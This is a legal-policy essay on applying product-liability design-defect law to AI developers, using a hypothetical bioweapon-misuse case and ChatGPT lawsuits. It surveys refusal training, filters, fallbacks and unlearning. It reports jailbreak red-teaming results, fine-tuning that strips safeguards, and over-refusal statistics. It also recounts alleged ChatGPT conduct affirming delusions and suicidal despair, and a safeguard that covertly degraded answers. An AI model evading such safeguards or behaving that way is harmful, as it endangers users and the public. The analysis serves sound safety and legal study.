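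The bill would also leave the balancing to the courts. It keeps each state's existing test for design defects and adds a long list of factors to consider, including access controls, misuse safeguards, monitoring and testing before release. It requires developers to keep records of much of this. The list omits the cost of these measures and the legitimate work they block. A court could consider them only in interpreting the word "reasonable" or in applying the state's own test. In most states, that test would still require the family to name a particular safeguard that the developer should have used.

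## Choosing the alternative safeguard to compare

The family's choice of safeguard can decide the case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives its users $10 billion a year in benefits and adds $100 million a year in expected harm from epidemics. The family could argue that the developer should never have released the model, should have trained it to refuse every question about biology, or should have added a filter that blocks only a narrow set of requests about making pathogens more dangerous.

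| Alternative | Expected harm averted | Burden | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $100 million | $10 billion | No |
| Refuse all biology questions | $90 million | $400 million | No |
| Narrow filter | $60 million | $25 million | Yes |

Only the narrow filter passes the risk-utility test, although it leaves $40 million of expected harm in place. The developer would much rather argue about the other two safeguards, because they fail the test.

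The comparison also depends on what the developer had already done. Suppose it had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and this training already stopped two-thirds of the misuse the filter would catch. The filter would then avert only $20 million in harm, which is less than its burden, and the developer could reasonably leave it off.

A plaintiff can propose several alternatives, but each one must have been feasible when the developer released the model. Each must also reduce the total risk instead of moving it elsewhere, and leave a product that serves the same purposes.

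### Feasible at the time

Under a New Jersey statute, a manufacturer has a complete defense if no "practical and technically feasible alternative design" existed when the product left its control, as the New Jersey Courts explain in their model jury instructions. An alternative counts only if it could have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. A plaintiff who gets past this defense must still show that the alternative was reasonable and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

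Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defense. The state of the art is what was possible at the time, which can be well ahead of what most companies were doing. Judge Hand considered such a gap in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have given the captains time to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one tug company on the coast routinely supplied its tugs with receivers. Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

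The one company that supplied radios could not establish a custom, but its example showed that a radio worked on a coastal tug at a price a tug company could pay. The family in the epidemic case could use a rival's safeguard in the same way. If another developer already runs a biology filter on a commercial model, the defendant can hardly call such a filter impossible. It could still argue that the filter would cost more or block more legitimate requests on its own service, since the rival may have fewer biologists among its customers. A rival's example is also better evidence for some safeguards than for others. A filter is a separate program, so a second company can probably build something similar, but the effects of refusal training depend on the rest of a model's training and may be harder to copy.

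The date used to decide which safeguards were available should depend on how the model is released. A saw is released once, as are published weights, but Ramakrishnan points out that a developer deploys a hosted model continuously and updates it at various points. It would make little sense to judge a hosted model only by what was possible on its launch day. If a good filter became available in March and the attacker asked for help in June, the developer could have installed it in time, so it is fair to judge the model by what was possible in June.

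### Less risk in total

After an accident, it is easy to describe a design that would have prevented it. Under New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-1*, another model instruction, an alternative that fails to make the product safer is not reasonable, even if it would have avoided one specific injury.

A biology filter could fail this condition by blocking so much protective work that it causes more deaths than it prevents. It could also fail if refused attackers switch to another model with weaker safeguards, since the filter would then only move the risk to another company. The family would have to show that at least some attackers would have given up or failed, and that this benefit outweighs the loss of any protective work the filter blocks.

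### A safer design or a different product

Courts do not expect a manufacturer to sell a different kind of product. In *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990), a Missouri state trooper was shot and killed while wearing a bulletproof vest that covered his chest and back but not his sides, where the bullet hit him. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict for his family because the vest had done what it was designed to do, and police forces could buy vests with more coverage if they accepted more weight and heat.

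A developer that publishes its weights could argue in the same way that anyone who wants a guarded, hosted model can get one elsewhere. But the trooper's employer was choosing protection for its own officers, while a person who downloads weights accepts a risk on behalf of everybody else. Car companies face a similar choice, and Ramakrishnan notes that they often strongly favor passengers' safety over pedestrians'.

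If the developer serves an open-weight model only through an interface, it is mostly the same product for someone who wants help with homework or code, but not for a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside server or a researcher who studies how the model works inside. Comment e to section 2 of the Restatement discusses a similar problem, using a toy gun that shoots hard pellets fast enough to injure children. If the product is a toy gun, then one that shoots soft gelatin pellets is a safer alternative. But if buyers want the realism of hard pellets, and a court defines the product by that realism, no safer alternative can exist, because the defining feature is the one the plaintiff complains about.

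Open weights raise the same difficulty. Many users value the freedom to alter the model, but that freedom also lets an attacker remove the refusals. If it defines the product, a hosted version doesn't count as an alternative, and the developer wins before the court compares risks and benefits. It would be better to treat a hosted version as a possible alternative and count the lost freedom among its disadvantages, where it may well be decisive. A judge could disagree and find that hosting substantially impairs the model's function. A careful plaintiff would therefore also propose something closer to what the developer released, such as publishing the weights after training the model to unlearn the most dangerous biology, or publishing them six months later.

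### Products with no safer version

Sometimes the plaintiff's underlying complaint is that the product should not have been sold at all. *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983) is the best-known case in which a court allowed such a claim. Gary O'Brien dived into an above-ground pool that held about three and a half feet of water. According to the opinion, his outstretched hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he struck his head. An expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the rubber latex used to line in-ground pools, but he knew of no above-ground pool lined with anything other than vinyl. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the pool defective if its risks outweighed its usefulness, even without proof of a safer alternative.

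The ruling did not last long. The New Jersey Courts' history of the state's product law describes a growing sense by the mid-1980s that broad liability unfairly burdened manufacturers. The legislature responded in 1987 with the state-of-the-art defense. It kept an exception for egregiously unsafe products that have little or no usefulness.

People shot by criminals made similar claims against handgun makers, usually without success. One exception was *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), brought by a grocery clerk shot by a robber. Maryland's highest court held that makers of "Saturday Night Specials", which are cheap, easily hidden and of little legitimate use, could be liable to the people shot with them, but it refused to extend that liability to handguns in general. Maryland's legislature overrode the decision in 1988 and created a board to decide which handguns dealers could sell. In 2005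 Congress barred most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse.

Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, counted only three times American courts had accepted liability for a whole category of product, and legislatures overrode all three. Supporters of such liability argued that some consumers cannot fully appreciate extreme risks, and that it would make very dangerous products scarcer. Toke replied that courts are badly equipped to settle the conflicting social interests involved. He wanted the Restatement's drafters to delete what became comment e, which allows for possible liability without a safer alternative when a design is "manifestly unreasonable". Such a design has little social value and is highly dangerous. He feared that lawyers would use the exception against cigarettes, alcohol and trampolines until it displaced the rule requiring a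 safer alternative.

The drafters kept the comment, but it would not help the family in the epidemic case, because a widely used general-purpose model does not have low social value, however dangerous it is. A model trained mainly to write malicious software might qualify, much as the Saturday Night Special did in Maryland.

Negligence law is more open to the argument that a company should not have sold its product at all. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court described a drug maker's duty as a continuum that runs from warnings to taking a drug off the market. He also quotes a British judge's remark that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. But courts can avoid the question by finding no duty, and the Restatement's volume on physical harm expressly allows this when the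 complaint is that the product was made at all.

### Different safeguards for different users

Under the Restatement's special rule for prescription drugs, section 6(c), a drug's design is defective only if its risks are so great compared with its benefits that reasonable doctors who knew about both would not prescribe it to any class of patients. Thalidomide shows why the drafters wanted such a rule. It caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it around 1960, but American regulators approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, under tight controls on who could receive it. A court that condemned the drug outright would have denied it to those patients.

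Courts have not embraced the rule. Nebraska's Supreme Court refused to adopt it in 2000, and critics object that it protects the maker of a drug with one good use even if the company could have made a safer drug. It is still a useful model for AI because it focuses on who should have access. Detailed help with virology may be worth providing to a vaccine laboratory but not to the public. Unlearning, which removes the knowledge for everyone, would then be a poor alternative. A better one would filter out this help for ordinary accounts but not for biologists whose identity and employer the developer has checked.

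The analogy also limits the developer's defense. Section 6(c) is so generous to drug makers because a doctor decides which patients get the drug. A developer could not justify giving the same help to anyone who signs up by pointing to its benefits for the vaccine laboratory. Controls on access may also need to be stricter than a pharmacy's, since a drug given to the wrong patient mostly harms that patient, while help given to the wrong biologist could harm millions of other people.

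### Safeguards that are not designs

One of Ramakrishnan's main objections to product liability is that some of the most important precautions are things a developer does, not features of what it sells. His examples are testing a model before release, having employees watch for misuse, and deciding whether a particular customer can be trusted with a dangerous model. Checking a biologist's employer, for instance, is not obviously part of a model's design. A jury instructed to consider the "cost of an alternative design" may not know what to do with a complaint that the company employed too few reviewers. Under the ordinary negligence instruction, jurors consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted, which easily covers that complaint.

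He adds that many safeguards mix the two. A program might flag suspicious use for employees to review, and how much review is reasonable depends on how good the program is. A developer might also monitor all its services with one model that is physically separate from them and never sends anything back. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be strained to call that model part of a product the company sold, and odd for liability to depend on such details.

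One reply is to evaluate the whole service. Judge Conway treated the missing age checks and reporting tools in *Garcia* as design choices, although neither was part of a language model. A customer of a hosted model buys access to a system the developer runs, and the system's monitoring and sign-up rules could be part of its design too. Sharkey similarly argues that a developer's choices about training data and testing can support a product liability claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product liability framework will sometimes distort how much those choices matter.

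The other reply is to add a negligence claim, which many states allow, but this also has limits. A California appeals court held in *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998) that a jury could not clear the design of a Chevrolet Blazer and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. That ruling was about negligent design, so it should not prevent a claim that employees ignored a warning.

The objection is persuasive for human monitoring and the vetting of customers, and the family should plead negligence if its case depends on either. Testing raises a further problem under both kinds of claim, because a test protects nobody until the developer acts on the result. In Jacob Irwin's suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, the model he used, with single questions, and that the model scored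 100 percent on one test about self-harm. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Testing long conversations might well have revealed this before release. But Irwin would still need to say what OpenAI should then have done, such as delaying the model or cutting long conversations short, because that step is the alternative safeguard.

Courts sometimes make it easier to prove that negligence caused an accident. Ramakrishnan describes *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 case in which a federal appeals court ruled that a jury may infer causation if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened.

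### What ChatGPT plaintiffs have proposed

The complaints against OpenAI vary a good deal in how clearly they identify an alternative. All of them contain allegations, not findings.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, proposes the vaguest alternative. Its design-defect claim says OpenAI could have built ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint," which a plaintiff could say about any product. The claim's other proposals are that OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety research teams, which are the kind of process Ramakrishnan has in mind. The state does name age verification and parental consent, but under a consumer-protection statute. It also alleges that ChatGPT's dangers, including human extinction, outweigh any benefit to the public. Like the handgun suits, this allegation challenges a whole product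 category, and it is in tension with the state's allegation that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida.

Irwin's complaint is more specific. He is a cybersecurity worker who spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals after ChatGPT praised his supposed discovery of faster-than-light travel. His lawyers argue that safer designs were "already built into OpenAI's systems", because ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material but was instructed only to take extra care with suicide. A company's own safeguard is even better evidence of feasibility than a rival's. However, a request for a copyrighted text is much easier to recognize than a delusion, which can look like enthusiasm for physics. The Tech Justice Law Project wants "hard stops" for conversations involving delusions, but does not define when a conversation should stop. Irwin once sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours, and a forced break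 after a fixed number of messages would have been easier to describe and test than a hard stop for delusions.

The most developed proposal is in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed in June 2026 for Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter Alice killed herself in July 2025. In its design-defect claim, the *Complaint* first states only that safer designs "were feasible", then criticizes the lack of a safeguard that automatically ends conversations about suicide. Elsewhere, Carrier's lawyers argue that OpenAI could have built one because its moderation system already scored each message for several kinds of risk and compared the scores with set thresholds. They add that Alice had expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times.

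Ending the conversation is a concrete measure with a working example, though it may not satisfy the condition about total risk. It would stop the model from affirming a person's despair, but it could also leave that person alone at the worst moment. Her lawyers also ask for refusals "that cannot be circumvented", which describes a result without saying how to achieve it. They allege that ChatGPT answered Alice appropriately through 2024, until OpenAI's updates changed its behavior. If so, keeping the earlier behavior may be a better alternative, because it was plainly feasible, served the same purposes and did not require ending anyone's conversation.

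### Stating the alternative

A usable proposal identifies the measure, the date by which the developer could have taken it, the users it would affect and the harm it targets. It also lists the existing safeguards that would stay the same with or without the measure, so that the comparison counts only what the measure adds. The table gives these details for the epidemic case and for a suicide case like Carrier's.

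| | Epidemic case | Suicide case |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A filter that blocks step-by-step help with making pathogens more dangerous | Restoring the model's earlier responses to suicidal messages |
| Date | Before the attacker's first request for such help | Before the first harmful exchange after the update |
| Users affected | Everyone except biologists the developer has vetted | Everyone who mentions suicide, including novelists and counselors |
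| Harm targeted | Epidemics that someone starts deliberately with the model's help | Suicides after conversations in which the model affirms despair |
| Safeguards held fixed | Refusal training and account bans | Crisis-line messages and the moderation system |

A plaintiff who is unsure about one entry can plead two versions, such as a filter with the exemption for vetted biologists and one without it. The jury would compare each version with the model the developer released.

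## What refusal training, filters and unlearning prevent and cost

The family in the epidemic case has named as its alternative a filter that blocks step-by-step help with making pathogens more dangerous. To apply the Hand formula, a jury would need to know how much of the risk the filter removes and what burden it imposes. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have published figures on both, for filters and for other measures the family might have named. The results vary considerably with who holds the weights, and the safeguard that holds up best after the weights are copied has to be in place before training starts.

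### Refusal training

After its first stage of training, a language model can only continue the text it receives, so it may follow a request for a bomb recipe with a recipe. To change this, developers first fine-tune the model on sample conversations in which an assistant answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones, which makes similar replies more likely. They then collect comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. The developer usually trains a second model to predict these choices and uses its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the comparisons favor a refusal when someone asks how to spread a virus and a full answer when someone asks how vaccines work, the model becomes more likely to refuse the first request and answer the second.

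Refusal training teaches a model which requests to refuse through examples rather than a written rule. Because the model generalizes from those examples, it will answer some dangerous requests that look unlike the ones it was trained to refuse, and it will also refuse some harmless requests that sound similar. Refusal training needs no extra computing for each request, because the same model writes both the answers and the refusals.

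Refusal training works fairly well against people who ask for dangerous help openly. Current models refuse between 59.7 and 98.4 percent of requests across several sets of harmful requests, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). Refusal training does much worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that a Claude model from Anthropic, their employer, refused 14 percent of jailbreak attempts when it had no filter. The attempts were meant to be difficult, so the figure does not describe ordinary malicious users, but the person to worry about in the epidemic case is unlikely to give up after one refusal.

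The training also gives little protection once someone has the weights. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that existing safety training has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning meant to undo it, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal rates vary widely between models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound risky. The least restrictive model refused 0.26 percent of the prompts, and the most restrictive refused 40.70 percent. One of the restrictive models, Llama-3-8B, declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content."

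The same audit found almost no relationship between refusing harmless prompts and resisting harmful ones (a correlation of −0.032). So a plaintiff can't assume that a model would have been safer if it had refused more often, and a developer can't excuse weak safeguards just by claiming that stronger ones always lead to more refusals of harmless prompts. But a comparison across companies is weak evidence of what one company could have done. Skilled developers may do well on both measures, which would hide the trade-off each faces when adjusting its own model. For some of the 21 models, no other model in the audit did better on both measures.

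Anthropic's results for a recent model are consistent with such a trade-off. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

The measured rate of mistaken refusals depends as much on the benchmark as on the model. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the models refused at most 2.8 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an older benchmark, but 15.2 to 45.2 percent of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Each side in a lawsuit could therefore cite a respectable benchmark that supported it. None of these percentages is the share of real users who get refused, because benchmark builders choose prompts that are likely to cause mistakes.

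A refusal rate can also combine the effects of several safeguards. A filter may block a request before the model answers, the model itself may refuse, or a second filter may block the finished answer. On a difficult part of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4 percent of harmless prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2 percent, so the filter accounted for nearly three-quarters of the over-refusal. If the family's alternative is a filter, only the filter's share belongs in the burden, B. Even that share may be too high, since the model might have refused some of the same prompts without the filter.

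For the epidemic case, the most relevant test would use real biology, as *RefusalBench* (2026) does. It gives 19 models 141 biological research prompts, along with 15 prompts that a well-behaved model should refuse because they have no defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. It mainly argues that refusal rates alone rank models wrongly. Two models could each refuse a tenth of all biology questions, one by declining the dangerous ones and the other by declining any that mention a virus. A jury shown only the rate could not tell which design was better.

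### Filters

In 2025, Anthropic built a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. It first wrote a "constitution," which lists permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as help obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote thousands of requests and answers of each kind. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, added simulated jailbreaks and a pool of harmless conversations, and trained two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

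Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of their filters by inviting 405 people to break it, offering rewards of up to $15,000. The testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some testers extracted harmful information.

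That version refused too many legitimate requests for everyday use, so the researchers built another, aimed at chemical weapons. The new version refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, while the model alone refused 14 percent of the same attempts. It raised refusals on Anthropic's public chat service by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computing. A developer should not combine the best figures from the two versions, because the thousands of hours of human testing were on the strict prototype. The researchers used automated tests for its successor, which is the version with tolerable increases in refusals and computing.

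The overhead has since fallen sharply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) compared the older pair of classifiers with three new designs, using a similar test with eight forbidden questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if a single method got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Design | High-risk breaks | Test queries | Production traffic refused | Computing compared with older pair |
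|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that checks answers alongside requests | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final version uses a simple formula called a linear probe to score text from numbers that the model already produces while it writes, which takes almost no extra computing. About 5.5 percent of traffic scores high enough to go to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The researchers ran this version alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, recording what it would have blocked.

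The 3.5 percent is a share of the older classifiers' computing, not the model's. If those classifiers still needed about a quarter as much computing as the model itself, the new version would add roughly 1 percent to the computing needed to run the model, which a developer could hardly call too expensive. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it may appear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but their own copy of the older design refused only 0.073 percent.

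The improvement in security is also less certain than the table suggests. The final version had one high-risk break in 198,000 queries. At the older design's rate, the expected number would be between three and four, but one or none would still occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The final version is probably better, but one break is too little evidence to say by how much. The one successful tester needed 30 hours, and no method got answers to all eight questions in the 1,736 hours of testing.

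Paid testers may also miss jailbreaks that specialists can find. No tester in the reward program found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A well-funded group planning an attack might have comparable skills.

These results do not directly give the fall in the probability of harm that the Hand formula uses. If a filter stops 95 percent of attempts and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting past it at least once in 14 attempts. But one good answer is seldom enough to make a weapon. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need detailed, reliable answers to most of the questions that come up, and could not tell which answers were wrong. The hours needed to find a universal jailbreak are therefore a better measure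 of protection than the share of attempts blocked. Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful. Two cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2 percent to 49 and 32.3 percent.

A developer can add a further check after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Fable 5 rates the safety of each conversation it has just had. The model flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. The check takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

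Even if the system wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless conversations, it creates a lot of work for reviewers when misuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 conversations in a million were harmful. The system would catch 78 of them and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads someone to review the conversation, and Zhang and colleagues have the model assign priorities for that review. The flags would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically.

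None of these checks protects a copied model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two products have identical weights, but Fable has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic concluded that Mythos without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the security of the weights matters as much as the quality of the filters.

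### Falling back to a weaker model

A developer can send a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, passing flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and telling users when this happened. The new filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. They affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

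Passing flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them lowers both sides of the Hand formula. The burden is smaller because a student whose homework triggers the filter still gets an answer, usually a good one. The harm averted is also smaller, because an attacker still gets whatever help the weaker model will give. The fallback removes only the risk that the stronger model adds to the weaker one. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because the filters consistently intervene. How reassuring this is depends on whether Opus 4.8 is safe enough for the public. The weaker models have their own safeguards, which the comparison should hold fixed.

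At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including many that were almost certainly harmless. It did the same with some cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this practice a "safety margin." A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes it less likely that a dangerous one will do so or that a minor jailbreak will reach anything harmful. The developer chooses the width of this margin, so a plaintiff who proposes "a biology filter" should specify how wide it would be. A wide filter and a narrow one built from the same software could produce different results under the risk-utility test.

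Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter by rewriting its rules and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent after the change. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company says it checked that the narrower filter still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't give the rate at which it misses them, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced protection.

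Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, which makes launching with a crude filter look reasonable. But once a better filter exists, the crude one becomes harder to defend to the biologists it blocks, or to a jury considering whether a rival developer should have had a similarly precise filter.

The cybersecurity filters have had more outside testing. A reward program for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past part of the filter, and the US government restricted access to the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could produce everything in the report, which suggests that the marginal risk was small. It still trained a new classifier,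 which blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but causes more false alarms during routine programming.

The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. These tests concern software, so they are only indirect evidence about a biology filter, even one of similar design.

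Anthropic retained the fallback for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the company sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and lets verified professionals apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises against using Fable for drug development. The company also charges users for some biology requests that the filter blocks before any answer, which it says it does to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Because the filter also checks files and search results, it can block users over content they did not type.

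A fallback is less burdensome if the user knows about it. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's launch safeguards, unlike the others, deliberately weakened the model's answers without telling the user. It applied to requests about building advanced AI models, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Critics objected that people could rely on a poor answer without knowing it had been weakened, and two days after the launch the company replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback. In the terms of California's jury instruction, secrecy would be a serious disadvantage of an alternative design, because a user who knows about a fallback can check the answer or look elsewhere.

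### Unlearning

The best-known method of unlearning is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published in 2024 with a test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could contribute to an attack: about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Researchers compare a model's WMDP score with its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Good unlearning lowers the WMDP score without changing the MMLU score.

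RMU works on the model's representations, the long lists of numbers that it computes internally as it processes each word. The developer assembles two collections of text, one on the subject to forget and one on general subjects to retain. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains the two aims of the training. On the first collection, it pushes the representations toward a random direction, so that later stages of the model receive something close to noise. On the second, it holds them near those of the original model. In symbols, the training minimizes

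‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²,

averaged over the text in each collection. Here h is the representation in the model under training and h₀ is the representation in the original. The random direction is u, a vector of length one, and c sets how far to push. The weight α sets how much the developer cares about preserving everything else. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant that adjusts the size of the push to each piece of text.

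On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the unlearning method cut the WMDP biology score from about 64 percent to 31.2 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reproduces the results. The overall MMLU score after unlearning was 57.1 percent, about a point below the original. College biology held up reasonably well at 63.2 percent, but virology scored 25.9 percent, almost the same as guessing.

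The drop in the virology score is the main objection to unlearning as an alternative. Unlearning removed knowledge of a whole field that vaccine researchers need, even though the average score barely changed. A developer could keep a second copy of the model with that knowledge intact for vetted users, and the safeguard would then depend partly on controlling access to that copy.

A low score also does not prove that the knowledge is gone. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* found that instructions in a prompt, which leave the weights unchanged, lowered scores on every part of WMDP, though less effectively than RMU overall. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that RMU's changes are hard to interpret, so a developer can't easily inspect the weights to see what it removed. The same paper says RMU requires a lot of computation,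 but the developer runs it once, not for every request.

Unlearning has done badly against fine-tuning, which is a harder test. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. That is far too little training to teach a model a difficult science from scratch, so the methods had probably hidden much of the knowledge without erasing it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, this kind of unlearning would delay a competent attacker only briefly. The weakness matters less on a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune, but there the developer could use a filter instead and avoid hindering the virologists.

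### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues quickly checked a large body of training text for suspicious terms, then ran a classifier on the flagged documents. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the text. Because the models were otherwise alike, the experiment comes close to the comparison needed for the risk-utility test, between the same product with and without one safeguard.

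The models trained on filtered text did poorly on questions about biological threats and were hard to teach the missing material. This tamper resistance, or resistance to later changes in the weights, lasted through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The researchers put it at more than ten times that of earlier methods applied after training. Screening the text used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

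The word "unrelated" is an important limit on that last finding. Text about how viruses infect cells is useful for vaccines as well as weapons, so a screen that removes enough of it to hinder an attacker will probably also hinder some legitimate virology. General reasoning and ordinary conversation can remain intact, as RMU's results showed. The burden would fall on a small group of scientists and would barely show up in tests of general ability.

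O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if the model could search the web. Filtering would therefore hinder an attacker who already has the right papers less than one who relies on what the model learned in training. It is also uncertain how far the results extend to much larger models, which may be able to infer more of the removed information from the data that remains.

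Timing would be the plaintiff's main difficulty in arguing for data filtering. A developer can add a hosted filter the week before an attack but has to screen training data before training begins. Applying data filtering to a finished model would mean training it again from scratch, at many times the cost of the screening. The plaintiff would therefore have to show that data filtering was feasible when training started, and that the developer had reason then to expect dangerous abilities. If the developer intended to publish the weights, data filtering is still a stronger alternative than unlearning, because it is the only one of these measures with good evidence of surviving a serious attempt to reverse it.

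### From test results to harm prevented

Anthropic's employees produced nearly all the figures for filters and fallbacks, including those on refused traffic and added computation. The company has the best data, but it also has an interest in the outcome. Outside testers did some of the red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a safeguard), but the company usually hired them or set the rules. The audit of 21 models and the data-filtering work are useful partly because they don't depend on one company's account of its own product. In a lawsuit, the family should ask for the underlying test records and for refusal rates among biologists, since the published averages cover mostly people who never ask about pathogens.

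Real misuse could be harder or easier than the tests suggest. Professional testers are better at breaking filters than most people who would want to start an epidemic, and a real attacker risks losing the account or being investigated. But an attacker may have months to spend, several models to choose from and no reason to report a successful method. Success in a test usually means that the model gives a detailed answer or picks the correct one of four options. An epidemic would also require materials and laboratory skill, so the share of epidemics a filter prevents may be larger or smaller than the share of answers it blocks. The figures below therefore measure how well each safeguard works, and a court would still need separate evidence about the risk the safeguard is meant to reduce.

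| Safeguard | Measured effect | Cost | Who bears the cost | If someone holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Refused 14% of difficult jailbreak attempts and 60–98% of openly harmful requests | Little computing; refused 0.3–41% of harmless but risky-sounding prompts, depending on the model | Users whose legitimate requests sound dangerous | A few dozen steps of fine-tuning can remove it |
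| Filter (Anthropic's figures) | Refused over 95% of the difficult attempts; a later version had one high-risk break in 1,736 hours | From about 24% extra computing in 2025 to perhaps 1% in 2026; blocked well under 1% of traffic | The developer for computing; mainly scientists and security workers for blocked requests | It no longer applies |
| Fallback to a weaker model (Anthropic's figures) | Limited help with cyberattacks to the weaker model's level | Under 5% of sessions at launch, with biology fallbacks down about 85% since | Professional biologists and security workers, who pay for some blocked requests | It no longer applies |
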